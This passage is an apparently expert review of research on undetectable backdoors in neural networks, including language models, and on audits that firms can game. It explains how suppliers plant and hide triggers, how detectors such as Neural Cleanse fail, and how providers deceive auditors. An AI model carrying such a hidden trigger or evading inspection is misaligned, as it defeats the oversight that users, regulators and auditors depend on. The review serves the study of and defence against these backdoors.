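This is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because none of the six tests looks for the pattern that would expose it, a direction along which the values fall into evenly spaced bands. Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models, again found no difference, and treated this as a check that the tests were sensitive enough, but comparing clean models can only reveal false alarms. Checking sensitivity would require a model with tampering that a good test should catch.

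At this size such a search would probably succeed. A large computer could try all of the roughly 150 billion ways to choose 10 positions out of 64, and lattice problems in ten dimensions are easy to solve. Collins and colleagues say they chose the dimensions for convenience and that these dimensions may offer no cryptographic security. The difficulty of the search depends on the number of non-zero entries in the key, because the remaining entries of each direction are genuinely random. Standard lattice encryption uses at least 512 dimensions, and a key of that size would fit in an image but not in a loan application with a few dozen fields.

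They did not reproduce the proof that links CLWE to lattices, which no experiment could confirm. They also left out detectors that choose each query based on earlier answers, and did not test whether the backdoor survives further training or random noise added to inputs.

### What the key is worth

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one does not remain exclusive to its owner. Every triggered input is the original plus the same key, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract the original from the altered version to get the key. The first customer of Snoogle's profile-cleaning service could then offer the same service to others. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor "highly replicable" and leave open whether a natural training method can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

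Collins and colleagues point out that if the backdoor is used repeatedly, a bank that logs its inputs might notice the same offset in many unrelated applications. The undetectability guarantee covers only the model, not the log. Once an investigator has the key, the supplier also has no plausible excuse. The product of an honestly sampled direction with the key has about a 0.2% chance of falling within 0.001 of a half-integer, so chance cannot explain the result if all 1,200 directions meet that condition.

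A more basic objection is that the key may not give its holder any special power. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those made with it. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that natural adversarial examples require much larger changes, of length about √D. But that figure comes from general results about how far a random input is from any classifier's boundary, and a particular classifier's boundary can be much closer.

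An experiment by Collins and colleagues supports the objection, although they don't discuss it. The real key reversed nearly all decisions, while random fake keys, added to the inputs as a control, reversed 48.9%. They correctly take this as a sign that the real key is special. But a random key still works about half the time. If the attempts are roughly independent, someone who can query the model and tries ten random keys has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of finding one that reverses a given decision.

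The reason is that these networks are very sensitive to their inputs. If x moves by a vector v chosen without regard to the directions, the average correlation between the old and new features is

exp(−2π²‖v‖²)

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. For a length of 0.5 this is already below 1%, so the new decision has little to do with the old one. The key in the experiment had a length of 2√10 = 6.3. A much shorter random change would probably have worked as often as the fake keys did.

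The key holder still has the advantage of knowing, without testing, that the change will work. This would help an applicant who gets one attempt and has no copy of the model. But for anyone with white-box access or enough queries, the backdoor adds little to what the model's natural weaknesses already allow.

The construction is also limited to networks with one hidden layer whose directions stay fixed after the random draw. Developers usually train every layer, which would change the directions' products with the key. For a key of length 20, moving a direction by 0.0125 along the key shifts its product by 0.25, and the feature no longer reverses. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. Later constructions use other methods to backdoor deeper networks.

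### Whether the hardness assumptions still hold

Several attacks on lattice cryptography appeared in 2026, many of them found by AI. None of the published attacks breaks the assumption behind Theorem 2.2.

In July, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. As The Hacker News (2026) explained, HAWK depends on the difficulty of finding a hidden transformation between two lattices, which is a different problem from LWE. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published cryptographic constructions. Each flaw was in what the designers had built on top of a hardness assumption, not in the assumption itself. Someone who plants a backdoor could make the same kind of mistake, for instance by choosing too small a key.

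In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems require exponential time. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), written with ChatGPT, describes how this leads to faster attacks on versions of LWE. The attacks' running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so they do not contradict the assumption, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. The attacks are also impractical. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the underlying algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

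On November 30, Anthropic published the most important result, a quantum algorithm for structured lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that these lattices have extra algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient, and that the main post-quantum standards use them. For a fixed number of structured components of size n, the algorithm's running time is about n^(O(log n)), only slightly worse than polynomial. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose members saw the results in advance, estimated that breaking even the smallest standard parameters with this algorithm would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

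CLWE is at least as hard as problems on arbitrary lattices, which need not have that structure, so the algorithm does not undermine the backdoor. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) notes that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other findings strengthen the case for their security. Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that three of the four papers support lattice cryptography.

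Two days later, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster. According to a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI, reported in *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), the agency was responding to separate weaknesses found by the two companies' researchers. The four papers therefore do not show what those weaknesses affect. As of December 5, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in actual use.

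Daniel Simon announced a result that would matter more if correct, a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem, which would also solve problems on unstructured lattices. In August, *A Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper* (2026) described the claim as unverified and its proofs as only sketches. CIRG's favourable view of unstructured lattices in November suggests that cryptographers had not accepted it by then. A similar claim failed in 2024, when Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for LWE. Aaronson's readers debated it in *That IACR preprint*, and it turned out to contain an error that Chen could not repair.

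These results do not settle the planted clique conjecture, on which the ReLU variant depends. That conjecture is narrower than the claim about lattices, because an algorithm that finds a planted clique in time n^(O(log n)) has been known for decades.

If someone finds a fast algorithm for CLWE, it will also expose backdoors planted years earlier, because every saved copy of a model contains its directions.

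## Undetectable backdoors in deep networks

The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues work only in networks with one hidden layer. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to networks of any depth by assuming that every supplier, honest or not, obfuscates its network after training, rewriting it so that it behaves identically but nobody can understand it. Suppliers could have a legitimate reason to do this, since readable weights can reveal trade secrets and even training data. Kalavasis and colleagues use indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes it infeasible to tell which of two equivalent programs an obfuscated version came from. A signature check like Snoogle's can then be hidden inside the obfuscated network.

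This guarantee covers any training method, and seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. But Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. The supplier would have to turn the network into a circuit of logic gates, scramble the circuit and turn the result back into a network. The guarantee also fails if honest suppliers deliver readable models, because the scrambling would then expose the dishonest one.

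Three constructions from 2026 do not use obfuscation. The first is by Bogdanov and colleagues, and the other two appear in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues).

| Construction | What the supplier changes | What the key holder can do | Undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random weights of the first layer | Make two different inputs look almost identical to the model | Proved, even against unlimited computing power |
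| Choudhary and colleagues | The last layers of a pre-trained image classifier | Send almost any image to one chosen class | Proved relative to a model with added noise, if Sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | The output layer of a trained image classifier | Send images of one class to another | Conjectured |

### A random layer with a blind spot

Bogdanov and colleagues consider networks whose first layer compresses the input. The layer multiplies the n input numbers by an m × n matrix A, where m is much smaller than n, to produce m outputs. An honest supplier draws every entry of A from the standard normal distribution.

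The dishonest supplier starts with the key z, a random list of n entries, each +1 or −1, and draws rows whose product with z is almost zero. Suppose the key is (1, −1, −1, 1) and an honest draw gives the row (0.8, −0.5, 1.1, 0.4). Their product is 0.8 + 0.5 − 1.1 + 0.4 = 0.6. Shifting each entry by 0.6/4 = 0.15 against the key gives (0.65, −0.35, 1.25, 0.25), whose product with the key is zero.

In a large layer, the shift is tiny. The product of an honest row with the key is typically about √n, which is 100 when n = 10,000. Cancelling it moves each weight by about 100/10,000 = 0.01, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1.

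To use the backdoor, the key holder adds z to an input x. The first layer then returns

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers receive only this output, so the whole network responds to x + z almost exactly as it does to x.

### Counting the possible keys

The tampered matrix comes from normal draws with a small correction, but that alone doesn't make its distribution the same as an honest one. Some matrices happen to nearly cancel many possible keys and others only a few. A supplier who picks the key first is more likely to end up with a matrix of the first kind, because more keys lead to it. Write N(A) for the number of keys that A nearly cancels. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the tampered procedure produces A with the honest probability density multiplied by

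N(A) / (average of N over honest matrices)

If N(A) were the same for every matrix, this factor would always be 1 and the two procedures would be identical. Undetectability therefore depends on how much N(A) varies.

There are 2ⁿ possible keys. Suppose that "nearly cancels" means that each row's product with the key is at most κ√n, for some small number κ. An honest row meets this condition for a given key with probability of about 0.8κ, and all m rows meet it with probability (0.8κ)^m. The average number of suitable keys is therefore about

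2ⁿ(0.8κ)^m

This number is large as long as κ stays somewhat above 2^(−n/m). Bogdanov and colleagues prove that N(A) then stays close to its average, and that the total variation distance between honest and tampered matrices is of order √(m/n). An inspector's advantage cannot exceed this distance, and training the later layers cannot increase it.

For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the distance is √(100/10,000) = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. An inspector who is equally likely to receive an honest or a tampered model will therefore be right at most 55% of the time, even with unlimited computing power.

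A simple test gets close to this limit. Cancelling the key slightly shortens each row, so the inspector can add up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. For an honest matrix of this size, the sum averages 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,400. For a tampered one, it averages about 999,900. This shortfall is much too small to establish tampering from one model. But over 1,000 models from the same supplier, it would be more than twice the standard error of the average, so a supplier who tampers routinely is more likely to be caught than one who does it once.

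### What the blind spot is worth

Anyone with the model can look for their own key. In the same example, the supplier's key reduces the products from about 100 to about 10⁻²⁸, while the best known fast method would reduce them only to about 10. If lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers think, no fast method could get them much below 1.

Bogdanov and colleagues call this gap the strength of the backdoor. It is the smallest difference in output that anyone can feasibly achieve without the key, divided by the largest difference that remains with the key. This strength grows as 2^(n/m), which is 2¹⁰⁰ or about 10³⁰ in the example. The Random Fourier Features backdoor has a strength below 1.

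The full formula also divides by √(nm), here 1,000, and by a factor for how unevenly the later layers stretch differences. That factor can be large because the networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small number, typically 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. In the worst case, each layer of leaky ReLUs multiplies that factor by 100. With ten layers, the guaranteed strength falls from 10²⁷ to about 10⁷.

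The proof requires three things of the network:

- The first layer is a compressing matrix of random normal weights, and training never changes it.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by very much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

Digital images meet the third condition, and random compression is a standard technique because it roughly preserves the distances between inputs. The second condition is the most restrictive. It prevents outsiders from finding two inputs that a later layer confuses, but it also prohibits later layers from compressing. That excludes an ordinary classifier, which has to reduce hundreds of numbers to a few class scores. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore built their demonstration around a network that turns pictures of clothing into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content. A linear classifier using these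 embeddings was about 89% accurate.

Unlike Snoogle's backdoor, this one makes distant inputs look alike, and it cannot by itself turn a rejection into an approval. In the example, z has length 100, and the key holder can add it several times to move further from x. In the demonstration, a visibly altered picture of an ankle boot ended up much closer to the original than another ankle boot did. This would help someone who wants a changed document to pass as the original, or two different items to count as a match. For a loan applicant, it would only preserve the decision that the unaltered application receives. As with Random Fourier Features, anyone who sees a single input before and after the change can recover the key.

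The demonstration is also too small for the theorem. With n = 784 and m = 256, √(m/n) is 0.57, which would leave an inspector a good chance of success. The formula also divides 2^(n/m) by √(nm), which here is about 8 divided by 448, well below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues left the exact distance for such sizes to future work.

Bogdanov and colleagues also tested whether four standard algorithms could find the key planted in a single layer. With 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted key gave an output hundreds of millions of times smaller than the best alternative found by three of the algorithms. The fourth, a lattice algorithm called LLL, found the planted key in layers with up to 50 inputs if the cancellation was too exact. These keys are far stronger than the counting argument allows at that size. With 30 outputs, an honest matrix would almost never cancel any key so well, so an inspector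 with unlimited computing power could recognise the tampering by trying every key. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no fast test could do so, but have not proved it.

### A sparse signal under noise

Most people who use an image classifier download one that somebody else has trained. Choudhary and colleagues describe an attack on this practice in which the supplier takes a finished classifier and modifies only its last part, a stack of fully connected layers, where every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The supplier leaves the earlier part, the encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, unchanged.

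The attack has four steps:

1. The supplier picks a secret sparse direction, a list of numbers that are mostly zero, and searches for a faint pattern of pixels that shifts the encoder's features along it. This pattern is the trigger, and it is the same for every image.
2. In the next layer, the supplier selects some units at random and adds a random multiple of the secret direction to the weights of each. These units now respond to the trigger, and those that respond most strongly define a new sparse direction for the layer after.
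3. In the final layer, the class that the supplier wants to favour gets the largest multiple, so the signal raises its score the most.
4. The supplier adds random normal noise to all the weights of the modified units, to hide the signal.

A normal image has little in common with a random sparse direction, so the added weights should hardly affect it.

To prove undetectability, Choudhary and colleagues needed a clean model to compare the backdoored one with. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues could compare tampered random weights with untampered ones, but a pre-trained model is one fixed set of weights from an unknown distribution. Choudhary and colleagues therefore created a reference by adding only the noise to the original model. They prove that if the noise is small enough, this reference makes the same predictions as the original on every image that the original classifies with a clear margin.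 A sound detector must therefore classify the reference as clean. The backdoored model differs from the reference only by slightly higher variance along the secret directions, and detecting this difference is the Sparse PCA problem.

The proof shows that a fast detector's advantage shrinks to zero as the layers get wider. It does not show how quickly, so the advantage need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

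Eggen and colleagues object that the reference is itself a noised model, not one that training would naturally produce. A test that recognised the noise would flag both the reference and the backdoored model, and Choudhary and colleagues would count the flagged reference as a false alarm. But honest suppliers have no reason to add such noise, so this false alarm would hardly ever occur in practice. An inspector who has the original model can also see immediately that someone has changed the weights. The theorem shows only that they cannot tell whether the change is harmless.

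### Whether the loss of accuracy would go unnoticed

Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The datasets were CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives averages over ten runs. The last column shows how often the trigger still worked after the user fine-tuned the modified layers on a few hundred clean images.

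| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, noise only | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Transformer | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | Convolutional | 91.1% | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
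| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN | Transformer | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | Convolutional | 88.7% | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | Transformer | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

They summarise the loss of accuracy as 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but the full results range from 0.2 to 9.1. Losses at the upper end are hard to call unnoticeable. The error rate of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and the standard error of such a measurement on 10,000 images is about 0.3 points. With an additive tolerance of one point, the Rashomon set would include only two of the nine backdoored models, the transformers for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

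A user who downloads a model does not usually have the original to compare it with, and mediocre accuracy is not evidence of a backdoor. But the user can look up how accurate similar models are. For example, the clean ResNet-18 in Ngo and colleagues' experiment was 92.29% accurate on CIFAR-10. A user who found 78.3% would probably choose another model, without suspecting a backdoor.

The accuracy loss also shows that the experiments do not match the theorem. Under the theorem, no fast test should distinguish backdoored models from the noised references. Measuring accuracy is a fast test, and on CIFAR-10 it would separate most backdoored ResNets from the references. The networks are evidently too small, or the signal too strong, for the theorem's limit to apply.

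An attacker may be able to restore the lost accuracy. When Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the convolutional network for CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass through the clean images, while the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. They present this as a danger for users, who might take the recovery as a sign that the backdoor is gone. But a supplier could presumably also fine-tune the network before delivery. Results also varied a lot between runs, especially on GTSRB, and the supplier can discard a poor run and try again.

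### Detectors that reconstruct the trigger

Many detectors try to reconstruct a possible trigger. For each class, Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest change that, when applied to all images, makes the model assign them to that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the others, the detector flags the model. This works well for triggers such as a small sticker in a corner, but can miss a faint pattern spread over the whole image. FeatureRE looks for the trigger's effect on the network's internal features instead, and UNICORN searches both the image and the features.

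Choudhary and colleagues ran all three detectors on ten backdoored models and ten noised references for each combination of dataset and network. The mean advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, and 0.12 overall. FeatureRE mostly flagged either every model or none. UNICORN did best on ResNet-18 for SVHN, where it flagged nine of the ten backdoored models but also four of the ten references.

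Even these low figures overstate the detectors' performance. They are averages of absolute differences, so flagging more clean models than backdoored ones can raise a detector's score. Neural Cleanse did this in four of the nine combinations. Counting such differences as negative lowers its average to about −0.01 and UNICORN's to 0.14. With only ten models in each group, a difference of 0.2 amounts to two models and could easily be chance.

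These results show that three existing detectors fail, a much weaker finding than the theorem, which applies to every fast detector. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that defenders should look for ways to neutralise backdoors without finding them first.

### Amplifying what the network has learned

Eggen and colleagues build their backdoor from what the network has already learned, instead of hiding anything foreign in the weights. A network that can tell ships from trucks must represent the difference as a direction in its internal feature space. Moving a ship image's features far enough along that direction makes the network classify it as a truck. The attack finds this direction and makes the network more sensitive to it.

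The supplier trains the network with an additional linear layer just before the output. It then collects this layer's responses to images of both classes and fits a simple classifier to separate them. The supplier takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, which leads from one class to the other, and keeps only its largest entries as the key. It modifies the additional layer's weights to increase their variance along the key, then multiplies this layer into the output layer, which restores the original architecture. Finally, it searches for a faint pattern of pixels that pushes images of the first class along the key.

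Eggen and colleagues tried this on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, with CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, for 16 pairs of classes in total. The trigger succeeded on 85% to 100% of images. Accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points for the transformers. For ResNet-18, it fell by 9 points in one case, from 93% to 84%, although the abstract calls the losses negligible.

They also ran each trigger on the corresponding clean model. In nine of the 16 pairs, the trigger also worked on the clean model more than half the time. The backdoor raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points on average, but by only 4 in two pairs. The comparison probably overstates the backdoor's effect, because they designed each trigger for the backdoored model, and one designed for the clean model might work better on it. The same objection applies more strongly to the Random Fourier Features backdoor.

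Eggen and colleagues tried several standard defences on the finished model. Pruning removes units that are inactive on clean images, clipping limits the largest weights, and a third method adds random noise to the weights. They applied each one as strongly as they could without reducing accuracy by more than 5%. The table shows how often the trigger worked for six of the pairs.

| Network | Change of class | Clean model | Backdoored | After pruning | After clipping | After noise |
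|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Basophil to eosinophil | 19% | 96% | 100% | 73% | 89% |
| ResNet-18 | Erythroblast to basophil | 49% | 90% | 66% | 54% | 55% |
| ResNet-18 | Lymphocytes to debris | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% | 68% |
| Transformer | Basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 75% | 92% | 93% |
| Transformer | Lymphocyte to monocyte | 25% | 98% | 44% | 78% | 71% |
| Transformer | Fat tissue to background | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

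They conclude that no defence neutralises the backdoor without making the model unusable. This is true of the defences in general but too strong in some cases. Clipping cut the lymphocyte trigger's success rate on ResNet-18 to 35%, not far above the 27% the trigger achieved on a clean model. For the erythroblast trigger, clipping and noise each removed most of the increase in success rate that the backdoor had caused.

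Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor for all 16 pairs, meaning that it identified the target class in fewer than half of ten runs for each pair. Eggen and colleagues limited fine-tuning to five passes through the data. They acknowledge that fine-tuning for long enough removes the backdoor, because it eventually amounts to retraining the network.

These backdoors are only conjectured to be undetectable. In the proof by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, the secret direction is random. Eggen and colleagues instead derive it from the network's own classes, so an inspector who knows the method can estimate it the same way the supplier did. The inspector would then have to decide whether the variance along that direction is higher than training alone would make it. Eggen and colleagues argue that this is impractical, because trained networks have many directions of high variance and nobody can describe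 mathematically what their weights should look like. For the same reason, they cannot prove that the backdoors are undetectable. They also don't know how strong the amplification can be before it becomes detectable.

The argument assumes that the client cannot train clean models for comparison, which is reasonable if the client outsources training because it lacks data or expertise. A regulator with the training data could train a few dozen clean networks and measure how much variance along the same direction normally differs between them. Such a test might fail, but Eggen and colleagues do not show that it would.

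### Language models

None of the three teams tested a language model. Eggen and colleagues expect their method to work on text too. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether a suitable trigger exists for words, which cannot change by small amounts as pixels can. Bogdanov and colleagues' construction needs a random first layer that stays fixed during training, whereas a language model's first layer is normally trained.

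Two constructions from 2024 cover language models. Words have no least significant bits in which to hide a signature, so Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text. The key holder rewrites a prompt so that it still reads naturally but encodes the signature, and the obfuscated model checks for it. The construction depends on both a good steganographic method and obfuscation, and they did not build it.

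Andis Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They call the resulting backdoor "unelicitable" because, without the trigger, nobody can feasibly make the model show the hidden behaviour, even with full access to its weights. Searching for bad outputs before release would therefore not reveal what the backdoor does. However, Eggen and colleagues point out that the construction is not fully white-box undetectable, so an inspector may be able to tell that something unusual is there.

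Most research on backdoors in language models concerns a different route, data poisoning. The attacker adds training examples in which prompts that meet a secret condition get a bad response, and the model learns the condition. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such a condition cannot have the protection of a digital signature.

Suppose that training receives information about the secret condition only through the labels, meaning which examples get the bad response. The model then learns from labelled examples alone to tell which new prompts meet the condition. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the condition equally well. If the condition is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to teach. This remains true if the attacker uses a secret key, because the key also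 reaches the model only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts contained lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, the backdoor had to respond if the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models recognised the condition in new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the condition depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, a problem related to Learning With Errors. The attackers' models memorised most of their training examples, but on new lists, both they and the defenders' models did no better than guessing.

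Three published attacks gave similar results. Their triggers were a type of sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' models recognised these triggers with 79% to 90% accuracy, and the defenders' models did so with 80% to 88%.

The main practical limit of the result is that the defender needs labelled examples, and there may be no triggered prompts to learn from before anyone has used the backdoor. Kaneko tried to obtain some with Piccolo, which reconstructs triggers from the model itself. To trigger the backdoor, a prompt had to contain every word or phrase on a secret list. For lists of one or two entries, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight, it typically needed about three times as many, and for ten, it usually failed even with 10,000 examples.

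Kaneko's theorem also concerns only reconstructing a trigger condition, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor. It does not restrict a supplier who controls the weights or the random numbers used in training, since that supplier can install a condition without teaching it by example, as Draguns and colleagues did. Kaneko also cites a result by Paul Christiano and colleagues about attackers who can choose the model's function directly. Such an attacker can use obfuscation to build a backdoor for which no fast method reliably recognises a triggered input, even when the model receives one.

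## What audits and disclosure rules can reveal

What an auditor can detect depends on what the developer must disclose. Chou and colleagues compare four levels of disclosure, each adding to the one before. They assume that developers do not lie outright but describe their work as vaguely as the rules allow. For example, a developer might record an edit to a model's parameters as "post-processing".

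Their comparison covers hard and soft manipulation. The table below adds two backdoors from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, one that checks for a digital signature and one hidden in the model's random numbers. The entries are based on argument rather than trial audits.

| What the auditor receives | Hard manipulation | Soft manipulation | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
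| Documentation and outputs | Missed: a vague description covers the edit | Missed: trying many models is normal practice | Missed: a vague description can leave out the verifier | Missed: the description of the training program is accurate |
| Plus queries | Missed: answers do not reveal edited parameters | Missed: the chosen model answers consistently | Missed: finding a difference would require a forged signature | Missed: no feasible test finds it if lattice problems are hard |
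| Plus training data and code | Caught: the code produces the unedited model | Missed: the code produces the same model | Caught if the auditor inspects the model itself, missed if they compare only predictions | Missed, unless the auditor can regenerate the random numbers |
| Plus a pre-registered search plan | Caught, for the same reason | Caught if the plan leaves the developer no choice | Same as with data and code | Caught if the plan takes the random seed from an outside source |

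### Whether data and code are enough

An auditor who has the training data and code can expose hard manipulation by rerunning the training and comparing the resulting unedited model with the deployed one. Comparing predictions may not be enough, because an edit aimed at someone outside the test cases may barely change the predictions on those cases, and a signature backdoor changes no prediction that an auditor could feasibly find. The auditor therefore has to compare the models' parameters, which also requires a copy of the deployed model.

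Auditing a model by retraining it and comparing the two versions works best if training is exactly repeatable. Training large neural networks often isn't, because parallel processors add numbers in a varying order and the rounding errors grow. Two runs without tampering then end with slightly different parameters everywhere, and an auditor could mistake a small edit for one of these differences. A signature verifier added to the model would still stand out, because the retrained model would not have one.

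The random-number backdoor is harder to audit because the supplier changes neither the data nor the code. Programs normally compute random numbers from a seed with a fixed formula. If the supplier discloses the seed, an auditor can regenerate the numbers and see that the tampered ones do not match. Searching for a convenient seed would not help the supplier. In the implementation by Collins and colleagues, even the loosest tolerance accepted only about a fifth of untampered directions. The chance that a seed yields 1,200 directions that all suit a given key is therefore effectively zero, at about 0.2¹²⁰⁰.

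A program can take its random numbers from a hardware device, which leaves no seed. An auditor then cannot regenerate the numbers, and the backdoor goes unnoticed. Chou and colleagues seem to assume that the seed is disclosed, since they expect an auditor who reruns the training of a softly manipulated model to get the same model. Rules that require disclosure of data and code should therefore also require the seed.

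### What queries can guarantee

Many auditors can only query a model. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked what such an auditor can guarantee if the firm changes its model after the audit. They assume the auditor knows which family of models the firm uses, such as linear classifiers. The firm may switch to any model in that family that agrees with every answer the firm gave during the audit, since the auditor could detect a changed answer by repeating the query.

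The auditor wants to measure the demographic parity gap μ, which is the approval rate in one group minus the approval rate in another. An audit with queries S and estimate μ̂ is manipulation-proof with error ε if

|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every model h in the family that agrees with the audited model on S

A random sample can give an accurate estimate and still fail this condition. Suppose a group has 2,000 applicants and the auditor queries 1,000 of them at random. The estimated approval rate will be close to the true one. But a firm with a flexible enough model could then approve or reject all the other 1,000, so the true rate could be anywhere in a range 50 percentage points wide.

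Yan and Zhang instead choose each query based on the earlier answers. Their method keeps track of all the models that fit the answers so far and picks the query that leaves the fewest further queries in the worst case. It stops when all the remaining models have nearly the same gap. No deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case, but the calculation is intractable, so they also propose an approximate version that needs more queries.

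Choosing queries carefully helps if the firm uses simple models, because a few answers then rule out many alternatives. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that it cannot help if the firm's models can fit any set of answers. An answer about one person then reveals nothing about anyone else, so no way of choosing queries beats random sampling. Before any queries, the gap between two groups' acceptance rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Querying a share s of each group reduces the range to 2 − 2s, so an audit of 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8.

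Researchers tested four types of model on three datasets. On the two larger datasets, the most accurate settings left a firm little room to manipulate individual predictions. But a firm could choose the settings that left it the most room, and in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, this reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness a firm can add after an audit of fixed size. Let N be the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if the firm reversed them, which means those it rejects in the favoured group and those it approves in the other. After B queries, a firm with unlimited flexibility can always widen the gap by at least

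(N − B)/s

where s is the size of the larger group. Take two groups of 10,000 with approval rates of 60% and 50%. N is 4,000 + 5,000 = 9,000, so after 1,000 queries the firm could still widen the gap from 10 percentage points to 90. No bank would want such a model, because its predictions would be nearly useless, and the formula ignores accuracy. The logistic regressions and neural networks in their experiments added less unfairness than the formula allows.

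These results concern group averages, and a single person has even less protection. A firm can apply Theorem 4.1 by keeping predictions fixed for everyone the auditor has asked about. A large enough model can then give the same answers to all past queries and still reverse the decision about someone else. The auditor can be certain of preventing this only by querying the target's own prediction.

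A firm may also give the auditor different answers from those it gives its customers. Chou and colleagues expect penalties to deter this kind of lie, but something similar has happened. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found.

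Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that a firm can always appear both fair and honest if it knows what the auditor will compare its answers with. They recommend that the auditor collect a private set of cases with known outcomes and become suspicious if the firm's answers fit those outcomes badly.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 people, split equally between two groups, a firm can hide a gap of one percentage point between the groups with two false answers. They propose a protocol that hides from the firm which answers the auditor checks. The firm must answer for a much larger set of people and commit to those answers, and the auditor then retrieves some of them with a cryptographic method that does not reveal which ones. To be confident of passing, the firm has to falsify many more answers,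 and the auditor can catch it by checking a few people whose real results they already know. In simulations on three datasets, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of detection.

Checking a random sample of results does little to expose a lie about one person. If a firm reports results for 2,000 people and lies about one, an auditor who knows the real results of five random people has only a 1 in 400 chance of catching the lie. The auditor also has to be honest, and *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers firms that manipulate an audit through a colluding auditor.

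Auditors can detect a change far more easily by querying a model if the change affects many outputs and they have a clean model for comparison. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) considers a company that charges by the length of a language model's responses and secretly trains the model to write longer ones. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, an auditor who knew the original model and the company's incentive detected the change after about one observation. An edit that reverses a single loan decision does not create a pattern like this across many outputs.

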